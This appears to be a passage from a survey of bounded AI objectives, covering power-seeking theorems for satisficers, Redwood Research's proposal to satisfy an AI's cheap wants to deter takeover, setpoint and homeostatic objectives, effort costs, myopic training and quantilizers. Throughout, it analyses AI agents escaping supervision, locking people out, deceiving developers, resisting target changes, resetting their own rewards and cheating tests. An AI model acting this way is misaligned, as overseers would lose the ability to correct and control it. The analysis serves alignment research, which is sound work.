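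Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six different orders. They use a threshold of 3. The table below adds two more thresholds, and counts an order as favouring survival if the satisficer is more likely to survive than to die.

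| Threshold | Orders that favour survival | Orders that favour death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 3, for example, two outcomes always pass. In the two orders where death has a utility of 0, both passing outcomes are fruit and Pac-Man survives. In the other four, death and one fruit pass, and he has an even chance of either. Whichever threshold applies, the probability of survival averages 2/3 over the six orders because two of the three outcomes require survival.

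The general theorem compares a set of options A with a set B that contains n copies of A. A copy is a part of B that one can turn into A by swapping outcome labels, without disturbing the other copies or changing the full set of available options. For every utility function and threshold, at least n times as many reorderings of the utility values make the satisficer more likely to choose from B than from A as do the reverse. In Pac-Man's case n is 2, since the cherry and the apple are each a copy of death. "Seeking power" here means moving to states from which the agent can reach many others, as Pac-Man does by staying alive.

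Having more options isn't enough without the copies. Suppose going right led only to two lotteries, one with a 70% chance of a cherry and a 30% chance of an apple, and the other with the chances reversed. If death, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a satisficer with a threshold of 8 now chooses death in four of the six orders. Going left still guarantees death, but going right no longer guarantees Pac-Man his preferred fruit, so when one fruit is worth 0, neither lottery has an expected utility above 7.

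The proof also requires finitely many options and an agent whose choice depends only on their expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli show that maximizers, minimizers and quantilizers that draw from a uniform baseline all have the same tendency. The theorem covers utility functions of any shape, including satiated ones, so capping an agent's utility function doesn't exempt the agent. But a satisficer that breaks ties by taking the most ordinary acceptable plan falls outside the theorem, because its choice depends on something other than expected utility.

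Random choice can lead this satisficer to power because it chooses outcomes at random, not movements. An agent that presses buttons at random achieves very little. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Reaching any destination requires keeping the car on the road.

The theorem counts reorderings of a utility function, so it doesn't predict what an agent with a given function will do. Suppose the bin agent can bring about 1,000 end states, 10 of them while staying under its colleagues' supervision and 990 only after escaping it. If at least one end state passes the threshold, a satisficer stays under supervision with a probability of 1%, averaged over all reorderings of its utilities. But if only the 10 supervised states pass under the designer's utility function, the probability is 100%. The theorem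 is most worrying when designers don't know which outcomes their objective will favour. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the 2021 theorem to apply to its extensions too.

Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Their results don't apply if a system's choices can't be redirected by changing its goal. Their example is DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, no matter how the game's items are rewarded. A better explorer can find the items in the other rooms, so changing the rewards for those items can lead it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect in this way, and that the tendency to seek power will therefore grow with capability.

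### Satisfying cheap wants from outside

Developers who can't control what an AI system wants may still be able to give it enough of what it wants. Redwood Research proposes that developers grant a system's unintended wants when doing so takes few resources, as long as the system isn't caught undermining their control. The system may remain a maximizer throughout, but it would have less left to gain by misbehaving.

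The procedure uses experiments to find out what would be enough:

1. Take a task like those the system will do in deployment.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for a system that gets caught, such as no payment or an average reward.
3. Choose a satiation fraction, for example 0.99.
4. Find a cheap outcome S such that the system is roughly indifferent between receiving S for certain, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
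5. Repeat this on other tasks until it is possible to predict S for a new task.
6. In deployment, give the system S whenever it appears to cooperate.

The developers should deliver what they offer in the experiments, because a system that suspects a trick has no reason to reveal its preferences.

The condition for cooperation follows from step 4. Give the neutral outcome a utility of 0 and the best cheap outcome a utility of 1, so that S has a utility of 0.99. Let p be the system's estimate of its chance of a successful takeover, and q its confidence that the developers will pay. If takeover brings the system only what it cheaply wants, and failure or non-payment leaves it with the neutral outcome, it prefers to cooperate when

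p < 0.99 × q

A system that is 90% sure of being paid cooperates unless it puts its chance of a successful takeover above 89.1%. If it is only 50% sure, the threshold drops to 49.5%. This condition resembles the one for paying risk-averse systems, but it doesn't require a concave utility function, because it assumes the system wants nothing from a takeover beyond the cheap outcome.

Some wants take surprisingly little to satisfy. Redwood Research discusses Alex, a fictional AI system from a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Alex cares about reward and sometimes deceives its developers to get more of it. They punish the deceptions they catch, which makes Alex better at hiding them, until it is confident enough to seize control. In Redwood Research's version, Alex wants the developers to calculate an update to its weights with a reward of 1, but doesn't care whether anyone ever uses the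 updated weights. The developers can satisfy Alex by calculating the update, then discard it and keep using the old weights. Redwood Research admits that such a specific want is unlikely to arise naturally.

In the proposal's hunger analogy, stable societies try to ensure people can get food honestly, because almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat. A comparison with dogs shows when satisfying a want also improves the work. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but if the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled food nearby, the dog has a better way to eat than obeying. An AI system that does alignment research is often like the unsupervised dog, because people can't check much of its work and flattering or misleading results may earn the same reward. If the reward is already secure, any wish the system has to help has more influence on what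 it does.

The analogy also suggests a danger, since people who no longer have to look for food have more time to organize a rebellion. In Redwood Research's example, 90% of a system's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and hostile. Once the 90% is satisfied, the hostile part drives the system's behavior, although the easily satisfied wants still give it a strong reason to avoid being caught. If the system values a successful takeover at V, compared with 1 for the best outcome achievable with few resources, it cooperates only when p × V < 0.99 × q. With V = 100 and complete trust (q = 1), a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01) is enough to make it rebel. The developers therefore need evidence that few or none of the system's remaining wants are ambitious, which is much harder to get than a list of its easily satisfied ones.

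Even a system that has only wants that are easy to satisfy will rebel if it is confident enough of success, whether or not that confidence is justified. Redwood Research notes that current models often attempt problems too ambitious for them to solve in one go. The experiments may not reveal this overconfidence because they use a lottery with stated odds, which a system may treat differently from uncertainty about its own abilities.

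Distrust lowers q directly. Developers have so much control over what an AI system believes that it may reasonably suspect they planted its memories of past payments. It may also expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its trust. Redwood Research recommends a consistent record of honest payment and, if necessary, arrangements that bind developers to their promises.

Finding out what a system wants may be the biggest obstacle at present. Redwood Research reports a small trial in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, had to explain the relevance of the Stamp Act to the American Revolution. The model could choose between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one sample it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it refused to choose. In both, it denied having hidden cheap preferences.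 The trial provides little evidence about what the model would do for a reward it did want, because there were only two samples and one used a flawed offer, which made the donation at least as good as the alternative whatever the model wanted.

Commenters on drafts of the proposal disagreed most about whether a satisfied system would still work hard. The desire for reward may keep a system working after its code has failed the tests ten times. A bonus on top of S can restore some of that incentive, but it also restores the incentive to impress whoever checks the work. Redwood Research therefore suggests omitting the bonus on tasks people can't check, if the system has better motives. Further training could make the system work harder while satisfied, but it could also make the system care more about the bonus and less about losing S, and then no easily provided reward would be enough.

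## Setpoint objectives and feedback controllers

A setpoint objective penalizes a surplus, whereas a satiated agent is indifferent to one and a satisficer accepts one. An agent can have a setpoint objective without being a feedback controller, which measures the gap between a quantity and its target and responds by a fixed rule. People often explain setpoint objectives by comparing them to a thermostat, which is a feedback controller, but the harmlessness of a thermostat doesn't show that every agent with a setpoint objective is harmless.

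### How a feedback loop works

A thermostat set to 20°C measures the room's temperature, compares it with 20, and switches the furnace on if the room is too cold or off if it is too warm. The furnace changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. Most thermostats allow a margin, for example by switching the furnace on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C, so that it doesn't start and stop constantly.

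Proportional control adjusts the strength of the response as well. The heating power is K times the gap, where engineers call K the gain. Suppose the room would settle at 10°C without heating, and each kilowatt of steady heating raises that by one degree. With a gain of K kilowatts per degree, the room settles where

K × gap = 10 − gap

so the gap is 10/(K + 1). A gain of 4 leaves the room 2 degrees too cold, and a gain of 9 leaves it 1 degree too cold. The room never quite reaches 20°C, because at 20°C the heater would be off. Dynamics and Control's *First-order system with proportional control* derives the same fraction, 1/(K + 1), and notes that it does not depend on how quickly the system responds. Integral control removes the remaining gap by adding up past gaps and increasing the heating for as long as any gap persists.

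A proportional controller for the bin could count the paperclips every evening and add K times the shortfall, or remove K times the surplus. If K is 0.5, it halves the gap each evening. If K is 1, it closes the gap at once. If K is 3, the target is 100 and the bin starts at 99, the controller adds 3 and gets 102, removes 6 and gets 96, adds 12 and gets 108, then removes 24 and gets 84. The gap doubles every evening until the paperclips run out. A badly tuned controller can therefore take extreme actions even when its rule is fixed and its target is modest.

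### An agent that minimizes squared deviation

Now give the bin agent an objective instead of a rule. It has to minimize the expected squared deviation from 100 paperclips. If m is the average of x, then x − 100 is the sum of x − m and m − 100. Squaring that sum gives both squares plus a cross-term, 2(m − 100)(x − m), which averages zero because x − m does. This leaves

E[(x − 100)²] = (m − 100)² + variance of x

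The agent can lower its expected loss by bringing the average closer to 100 or by making the number vary less. Suppose it fills the bin to 100 every evening, and by morning colleagues have taken some paperclips and added others. The morning count averages 100, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5. If the agent locks its colleagues out, the standard deviation falls to 1.

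| Plan | Average | Standard deviation | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the bin to 100 | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Fill it to 120 | 120 | 5 | 425 |
| Fill it to 100 and lock people out | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The objective discourages surplus paperclips, as its designer presumably intended. It also rewards the agent for locking out its colleagues.

A satiated maximizer with utility min(x, 100) can protect itself more easily, by overfilling the bin. If it fills the bin to 120 and the overnight changes follow a bell curve, the bin is short on only about 3 mornings in 100,000. A lock would then save it less than a thousandth of a paperclip per night on average. The setpoint agent can't use a surplus as a buffer, so it can reduce its loss only by controlling whatever changes the number of paperclips. Penalizing excess therefore removes a fairly harmless precaution and strengthens the motive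 for a more intrusive one.

The variance also includes the agent's own errors. If the agent fills the bin according to a camera that miscounts with a standard deviation of 2, the miscounts add 4 to the expected loss, and a perfect camera would remove that 4. Such gains shrink as the agent takes more precautions. Locking people out reduces the expected loss by 24, and all further precautions together can reduce it by at most 1 more.

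### When the best policy is a feedback rule

If this agent has as few options as a simple controller, it behaves exactly like one, so the squared formula does not distinguish it from a thermostat.

Let e be the surplus each evening, x − 100, which is negative when the bin is short. The agent can add u paperclips, or remove some by choosing a negative u. Overnight, colleagues change the number by a random amount with mean zero and variance 25. Suppose the agent minimizes the long-run average of a nightly penalty, e² for the deviation plus 2u² for handling paperclips.

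To find the best u, suppose that starting from a surplus of e, instead of on target, adds Pe² to all present and future costs, for some number P. The agent then chooses u to minimize

2u² + P(e + u)²

The minimum is at u = −Pe/(P + 2), where this expression equals 2Pe²/(P + 2). Adding tonight's cost of e² must give Pe² again, so

P = 1 + 2P/(P + 2)

The positive solution is P = 2, which gives u = −e/2. The best policy is therefore to close half the gap every evening, which is a proportional controller with a gain of 0.5. More generally, if a system responds linearly to an agent's actions and to random disturbances, and the agent's objective is quadratic, the optimal policy is a fixed feedback rule. Someone watching the bin could not tell whether a planner had worked out the rule or an engineer had built it in.

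The planner and the proportional controller behave differently when another action, such as buying a lock, becomes available. The average cost per evening under this rule is P times the overnight variance, or 2 × 25 = 50. Locking people out reduces the variance to 1 and the cost to 2, so the planner will buy a lock if it costs less than 48 per evening. The proportional controller won't buy one at any price, because its rule only sets how many paperclips to add or remove.

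If someone keeps opening a window on a cold night, a thermostat keeps turning the furnace on but does nothing to keep the window closed. It can only switch the furnace on and off, and has no way to find other means of keeping the room warm. It is harmless because of these limits and because the furnace is fairly small. Giving the same target to an agent that searches through many possible plans provides none of this protection.

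### Large deviations and tolerance bands

A squared penalty has no worst value, so a remote chance of a huge deviation can outweigh everything else. Suppose x counts all the paperclips in the office, and the ordering software has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the office with a million too many. This adds

0.000001 × 1,000,000² = 1,000,000

to the expected squared loss. The agent would rather have no paperclips at all, at a loss of 10,000, than accept this risk. Disconnecting the software is worth 40,000 times as much to it as removing all the ordinary overnight variation.

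| Penalty | Expected loss from ordinary variation | Added by the one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gap squared | 25 | 1,000,000 |
| Size of the gap | about 4 | 1 |
| Gap squared, but never more than 10,000 | 25 | 0.01 |

Disconnecting faulty software may be sensible, but the same arithmetic applies to far-fetched dangers and to threats from anyone who can credibly promise to cause a large enough deviation. Capping the penalty fixes this, but the utility function is then no longer concave. Once the office is 100 paperclips off target, the capped penalty can't increase, so the agent will accept any gamble that offers some chance of getting closer.

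Another change is to use a tolerance band, a preferred range with a penalty for leaving it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes one for each of a machine's internal variables, such as energy or temperature. For the bin, the range might be 90 to 110 paperclips, with a penalty equal to the squared distance to the nearer edge. If the number follows a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the expected loss is about 0.29. Locking people out then reduces the expected loss by only 0.29, compared with 24 before. If the agent is certain that colleagues never move more than ten paperclips in a night, locking them out doesn't reduce it at all.

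A band is a form of satiation, since utility is flat inside it. It restrains the agent only if it is wide enough for ordinary disturbances, and only in the variables it covers. *Interoceptive machine framework* adds the cost of leaving the range to a separate task objective, with a weight that sets how much the machine's internal state matters compared with the task. More may still always be better under the task objective. Outside the range, the framework allows a machine in worse condition either to choose its actions less randomly ("conservative" regulation) or to explore more ("active-search" regulation).

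### Rewards for getting closer to the target

An animal has to keep many quantities near their targets at once, and has to learn which actions help. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model this as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their agent has internal quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, with setpoints h₁*, h₂* and so on. Its "drive" measures how far it is from all of them together:

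D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where the numbers n and m set the shape of the function. The reward for an action is the fall in drive, D before minus D after.

For the bin agent, let D be the squared gap, which is the case n = 2 and m = 1. If the bin starts at 60 paperclips, D is 1,600. Filling it to 100 earns a reward of 1,600. Adding ten more earns −100, and removing them again earns 100. Without discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to

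(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As D is never negative, the total can't exceed the starting drive, D₀. The agent therefore gains nothing by emptying and refilling the bin.

Metoyer shows that the cap also holds when later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of γ, the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1)D_T

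and everything after D₀ is subtracted. Metoyer's agents have three needs that start at 0.5, and their drive is the sum of the squares, which gives the cap of 0.75. The proof also covers an agent that can reset its own needs to zero. Such an agent can collect the whole starting drive in one step without doing any of the work that the needs were supposed to encourage.

Another weakness of the undiscounted total is that it depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. An agent that leaves the bin at 60 all day and fills it at the last minute earns the same 1,600 as one that fills it immediately. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to walking over a hill between two fixed points. If ascents count as punishments and descents as equally large rewards, every route has the same total. Discounting makes the totals differ, because the agent does better by getting its rewards early and its punishments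 late. Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy that maximizes discounted drive-reduction reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations from the setpoint.

A discounted drive-reduction reward therefore has the same effect as a setpoint objective, including the incentive to lock people out. Suppose the bin agent starts with exactly 100 paperclips, so that D₀ is 0 and its total reward can never be positive. If the squared gap averages 25 every morning, the agent's expected discounted total over an unlimited run is −25, whatever the discount factor. If the agent locks the door, the expected total is −1, so it gains 24 even though its total reward is capped at zero.

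An extra reward for each portion can raise an agent's target and remove the limit on its total reward. Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating by assuming that very tasty food earns a bonus T in addition to the reward for reducing drive. With a squared drive and portions of size K, this is equivalent to raising the setpoint by T/(2K). If the bin agent adds paperclips in packs of ten, a bonus of 100 per pack makes it behave as if its target were 105, and a bonus of 1,000 moves the target to 150. The agent can also take ten paperclips out, put them back and collect the bonus again, so its total reward no longer has a limit.

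### Acting before there is a gap

A learning agent can respond to a signal that predicts a temperature change, whereas a thermostat responds only after the temperature has changed. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but this effect faded away over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same when it could choose between a warming response and doing nothing.

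Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it can be optimal for an agent that is exactly on target to create a small error now if this prevents a larger one later. Suppose the bin agent knows that the cleaners will take 20 paperclips tonight. If it leaves the bin at its target of 100, the squared gap is 0 this evening and 400 tomorrow. If it puts in 110, the squared gap is 100 both times, for a total of 200.

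The temporary errors can be large. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its setpoint but helps the body recover from an infection. If the bin agent counts its loss every hour, it may empty the bin for an hour to fit a lock. This adds 9,975 more to its loss than an ordinary hour would. If the lock then reduces the loss by 24 an hour, it makes up for the added loss in about 17 days.

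Yoshida and colleagues note that keeping an agent's internal state on target becomes an optimal control problem when the agent knows how that state and its environment work. They suggest thinking of animals as foraging for "control forces" that regulate their internal state. These forces are food and water for an animal, and include locks and cameras for the bin agent.

Keramati and Gutkin also report simulations in which learners avoided extreme deviations without ever having experienced them. The learners started 30 units from the setpoint and moved one unit at a time. One learner stayed within 40 units of the setpoint for a million steps. Among 100,000 learners that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely, and each such step is punished, which makes the learner less likely to repeat it. This explanation depends on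 small steps, because an agent that can order a million paperclips in a single action is punished only after it has placed the order.

### Pihlakas's case for several setpoints

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas proposes giving an AI agent many setpoint objectives at once. He suggests scoring the agent by

−(w₁ × gap₁² + w₂ × gap₂² + …)

where each gap is the distance of one quantity from its target and each weight w reflects the importance of that goal. He argues that such an agent would balance its goals, avoid extremes, rest when it had done enough and accept correction.

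The balancing follows from the formula. If the weights are equal, reducing a gap of 50 by one unit improves the score by 99, while reducing a gap of 10 by one unit improves it by only 19. If both reductions take the same effort, the agent works on the larger gap. Extra food can't make up for a lack of drink, because food beyond its target makes the score worse. Pihlakas reports that workforce planning algorithms he built on these principles have worked well for 15 years, which is evidence that the balancing is practical. But planning software only selects among schedules, much as a thermostat only switches between on and off, so its record is weak evidence about an agent with a wide choice of actions.

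The formula gives weak protection to a goal such as harming nobody, because a squared penalty is flattest near its target. With a target of zero and a weight of 1, harming one person adds a penalty of only 1, while the bin agent gains 24 by locking its colleagues out. Pihlakas allows a negative target for such goals. With a target of −10, harming one person adds 11² − 10² = 21 to the penalty. A large weight also helps, but someone has to choose a suitable one.

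In the drive formula, a large gap in one quantity reduces the reward for fixing another if n is greater than m and both are above 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, closing a gap of 2 paperclips earns a reward of 4 when there is no other gap, but only about 0.85 when the agent is also 3 staples short. Keramati and Gutkin include this effect because it matches animal behaviour, such as hunger suppressing interest in sex. The effect would be unwelcome if the large gap were in the agent's work and the small one in a safety goal.

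Pihlakas also expects extreme effort on one goal to become hard to justify, because it would push other quantities away from their targets. This works only if the agent has other goals that the side effects would harm. If the bin agent's only goals are paperclips and staples, locking the door doesn't change the number of staples. Pihlakas therefore includes goals such as low impact and preserving people's autonomy. These can work well alongside a setpoint objective because the agent can gain at most 25 however much it controls the bin, so a penalty of 30 for locking people out will stop it.

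### Will it rest, and will it accept correction?

According to *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, an agent that has reached all its targets is content to remain idle and doesn't look for further improvements. This follows from the objective alone only if every variable is at its target and will stay there, and the agent is certain of both. Even then, the agent is indifferent between resting and any other action that leaves every variable at its target.

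The bin agent's expected loss is 25, so it can still gain by acting. To make it stop, a designer needs to add something, such as a rule that responds only to the measured gap, a penalty on effort, or another goal that the available precautions would violate. Pihlakas remarks that reaching a target approximately is often enough. Small gaps add little to a squared penalty, but an agent that minimizes the penalty will still close them if doing so adds no other penalty.

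Correction raises a similar problem. Suppose the bin agent's objective is −(x − 100)² and its colleagues want to change the target to 200. After the change, the agent would put 200 paperclips in the bin, which scores −10,000 under its current objective. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if the bin already holds exactly 100.

A designer could instead measure the gap from the current target. The agent would then not care about the number 100 itself, but it could lower its loss by persuading its colleagues to set the target to the number already in the bin. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist changes to the target nor to cause them, and he says the details still need work and testing.

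He expects cooperation because the targets may change by design, so the agent needn't plan far ahead. That is an assumption, since the squared penalty doesn't specify how far ahead the agent looks. The assumption is useful if it holds, because an agent that looks only a day ahead won't empty the bin to fit a lock that takes 17 days to make up for the resulting penalty.

Pihlakas also proposes goals such as "be agreeable" and avoiding harm to the operators, which would act as a partial off switch. Any willingness to accept correction then comes largely from these goals. The setpoint form helps by limiting what the agent can gain from resisting, as long as its present loss is small.

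In the comments, one reader describes an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and objects that it could delegate the work to a less restrained copy of itself. Pihlakas replies that homeostasis is one of several necessary properties and that he doesn't claim it is sufficient. He also questions the example, because people who ask for 100 paperclips probably intend to take them away and use them, and the agent then has no need to keep 100 in the bin. If the designer scores the paperclips delivered instead of those in the bin, a colleague who takes some is no longer a disturbance. This removes the motive for the lock in this example, but it changes the quantity being scored rather than the shape of the utility function.

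Another reader supports the approach for agents of roughly human intelligence and speed that can't create many copies of themselves. A third suggests training a model on five different tasks at once, so that it learns to divide its time among them and move on once it has done one thoroughly.

### Open difficulties

Pihlakas lists nine difficulties. They include accepting new targets, large discrepancies that a measure splits into many small ones, and needs that return every day. Others concern how an agent divides its effort and whom it has to obey:

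- An agent that kept food and drink perfectly balanced at every moment would spend most of its time running between them and get too little of both.
- Giving one goal absolute priority could cause extreme losses in the goals below it, while an ordinary weight allows the agent to trade the goal away.
- People may come to depend on a system so much that they can't afford to switch it off. Pihlakas suggests that they might slow it down gradually instead.

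Several agents can also have conflicting targets. Suppose one controller has a target of 100 paperclips in the bin and another has a target of 120. Each closes half of its own gap every day, one in the morning and the other in the evening. The number ends up alternating between about 107 and 113. Two simple controllers will continue this indefinitely, but two planners would each gain by preventing the other from changing the number. Pihlakas expects that such agents will need a hierarchy of authority, with audits that hold those at the top responsible.

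Some goals, such as making money, have no natural target. If each dollar of profit adds one point to the score, a profit of $100 would make up for a gap of 10 in a setpoint goal with a weight of 1. Pihlakas recommends concave functions for such goals. If the score for y dollars is ln(1 + y), making up for the same gap requires a profit of more than $10^43. This protects the setpoint goal in practice, although a large enough profit would still outweigh the gap.

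A squared penalty causes the opposite problem when the agent can't reach a target. Suppose one goal is 1,000 units off target and an hour's work reduces that gap by only one unit. This improves the score by 1,999. Spending the same hour closing a gap of 20 in another goal would improve the score by only 400, so the agent keeps working on the nearly hopeless goal and neglects the one it could achieve. Pihlakas compares the unreachable goal to a "negative utility monster" that takes up all the agent's attention, and concludes that the agent must sometimes abandon a target. The squared penalty gives it no reason to do so, because each unit of progress is worth more when a goal is further from its target.

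## What makes an agent stop: effort costs, limited search and other choice rules

An agent stops working towards a goal when the effort of the next step outweighs the utility the step adds, or when something outside its utility function keeps it from taking or considering the step. Most of the agents so far have had no penalty for effort. Adding one changes how much the shape of u matters.

### When effort has a cost

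Suppose n units of effort produce n paperclips, and each unit costs the agent c units of utility. A maximizer picks the n with the highest value of

u(n) − c·n

If u is concave, the agent keeps working until the marginal utility u′(n) of another unit of effort falls to c.

| Utility function | Marginal utility | Stops at, if c = 10^−3 | Stops at, if c = 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | never | never |
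| √n | 1/(2√n) | 250,000 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| ln(1 + n) | 1/(1 + n) | 999 | about 10^9 |
| n/(1 + n) | 1/(1 + n)² | about 31 | about 31,600 |
| 1 − e^(−n) | e^(−n) | about 7 | about 21 |
| min(n, 100) | 1 up to 100, then 0 | 100 | 100 |

If effort has no cost, only the last of these agents eventually has no reason to keep working. Adding a cost also makes the agents with utilities √n and ln(1 + n) stop, even though their utility has no upper bound.

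A ceiling on utility helps because it limits the total benefit of effort. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and each unit of effort costs c, the agent never uses more than 1/c units, which is 1,000 when c is 10^−3 and a billion when c is 10^−9. How far below that limit it stops depends on how fast marginal utility falls. For example, the function 1 − 1/ln(e + n) rises from 0 towards 1 but flattens slowly. With this function, the agent stops at about 57 units when c is 10^−3 and at about 4.3 million when c is 10^−9.

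The comparison between the two effort costs matters because better tools lower the effort cost. When it falls by a factor of a million, the agent with utility ln(1 + n) works a million times as much, the agent with n/(1 + n) about a thousand times as much, and the agent with 1 − e^(−n) only three times as much.

A designer who sets the effort cost also has to know the size of the reward, because multiplying the paperclip score by 1,000 and leaving the effort cost unchanged has the same effect as dividing the effort cost by 1,000.

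An effort cost also limits how much certainty the agent seeks. For the satiated bin agent that recounts its paperclips, the first count was worth 0.0099 and each later count was worth a hundredth of the one before. The agent therefore counts once if the effort cost per count is 10^−3, and four times if it is 10^−9.

The cost per unit of effort matters more for large projects. Suppose building the vault takes 10,000 units of effort and raises the chance of a full bin from 0.98 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0199. At a cost of 10^−3 per unit, the vault costs 10, so the agent doesn't build it. At 10^−9 per unit, it costs 0.00001, so the agent does. In general, if an agent already has a probability p of success and each unit of effort costs c, it puts at most (1 − p)/c units into precautions. Here that is 20 units at the higher cost and 20 million at the lower.

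The effort cost has to cover every kind of effort. If it covers only electricity, the agent may use its colleagues' time instead. It also has to cover safety checks. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas warns that an agent with a very strong safety constraint might use all the resources in the universe to verify that it is safe, unless further checks also bring diminishing returns.

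### Few actions, little search and a short horizon

Other limits change how the agent chooses without changing u. The crudest is to give it few actions, as with the thermostat, or little time to search. Suppose that one in a million of the plans an agent generates is a disaster that happens to get the highest score. An agent that compares 100 plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares ten million will almost certainly find one.

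This limit weakens whenever someone adds computing power, or when the agent learns to look for high scores directly instead of trying plans at random. Restricting the agent's output is also a weak limit, because reducing the number of available actions does little to limit what each one can do. An agent that can send only a 20-bit message has about a million messages to choose from, and one of them may be a command that starts another program.

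An agent with a short horizon counts only results that come soon. If the vault takes three days to build, an agent that cares only about tonight's bin has no reason to start it. For the same reason, it won't begin a useful three-day project, and it won't mind leaving its colleagues without supplies tomorrow.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, discusses a way to recover some of the lost foresight. Developers train the agent myopically, so that each step earns a reward only for itself. A trusted overseer looks ahead on the agent's behalf and bases part of that reward on how good the step looks as part of a plan.

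The paper's example is an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training can teach it to write tests that are easy to cheat, because the reward for later passing them also reinforces writing them. Under myopic training, the agent's reward for writing the tests depends only on the overseer's opinion of them. The overseer doesn't need to notice the trick, because tests that cover few cases look less useful than good ones. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Farquhar and colleagues found that this method can prevent such multi-step cheating in agents built on language models. A highly capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval within a single step. The paper also notes that developers have not tested most other ways of limiting optimization in frontier systems, so it is unclear how much these would reduce performance.

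### Quantilizers

The safety guarantee for a quantilizer that draws from the best fraction q of its baseline follows from one fact. If the baseline gives a plan a the probability D(a), the quantilizer gives it a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is zero or more and which the designer need not know. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·h(a)

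so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. If the clerks' plans for the night cause 50 pence of damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most £50 on average.

No other choice rule does better under the same guarantee. A rule that gave some plan a probability above D(a)/q would break the bound if that plan were the only harmful one. The best an agent can do is therefore to quantilize, giving each plan its full D(a)/q, from the best plan down, until the probabilities add up to 1.

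The bound covers only harm and does not cover benefits that the agent gives up. Suppose the baseline has 100 equally likely plans. One has a hidden effect of −1,000, another has one of +1,000, and the rest have none. The baseline's hidden effects average zero, so it looks safe. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes the single plan with the highest explicit score, which may be the one with the hidden effect of −1,000.

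In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when this can happen. The agent's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward it knows and a hidden reward it doesn't. Human demonstrations supply the baseline, and their hidden reward averages at least −k. If the hidden reward is never above zero, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q. If the hidden reward has a floor but no ceiling, pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilization. If it has neither, only imitation has any guarantee.

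Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed explicit rewards:

- a car in a valley earned reward for being far to the right, when the real aim was to reach the finish quickly
- a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep hopping forwards
- a pinball player earned its game score, although the designer did not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers.

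In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximize the explicit reward exploited the flaw and had worse true performance than the quantilizers. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Only pinball met the condition for the guarantee, so the theory did not predict where quantilization would help. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to exact draws from the true baseline, whereas these agents learned an approximation from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

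Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a plan to build a vault has ten steps, and clerks take each step one time in ten. The whole plan then has a baseline probability of one in ten billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides on each step separately may take every step with certainty and so build the vault. If it draws whole plans instead, the probability of the vault is at most one in a billion, but this takes more computation because there are so many possible plans.

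A low q also weakens the limit on harm. If only one ordinary plan in a trillion would solve a hard problem, the agent needs a q of about one in a trillion to have a good chance of finding it, and harm can then be a trillion times the baseline's. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted baseline would come from. Records of what people did may be enough for routine office work, but they are not enough for work that nobody has done before.

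### Aspirations instead of maxima

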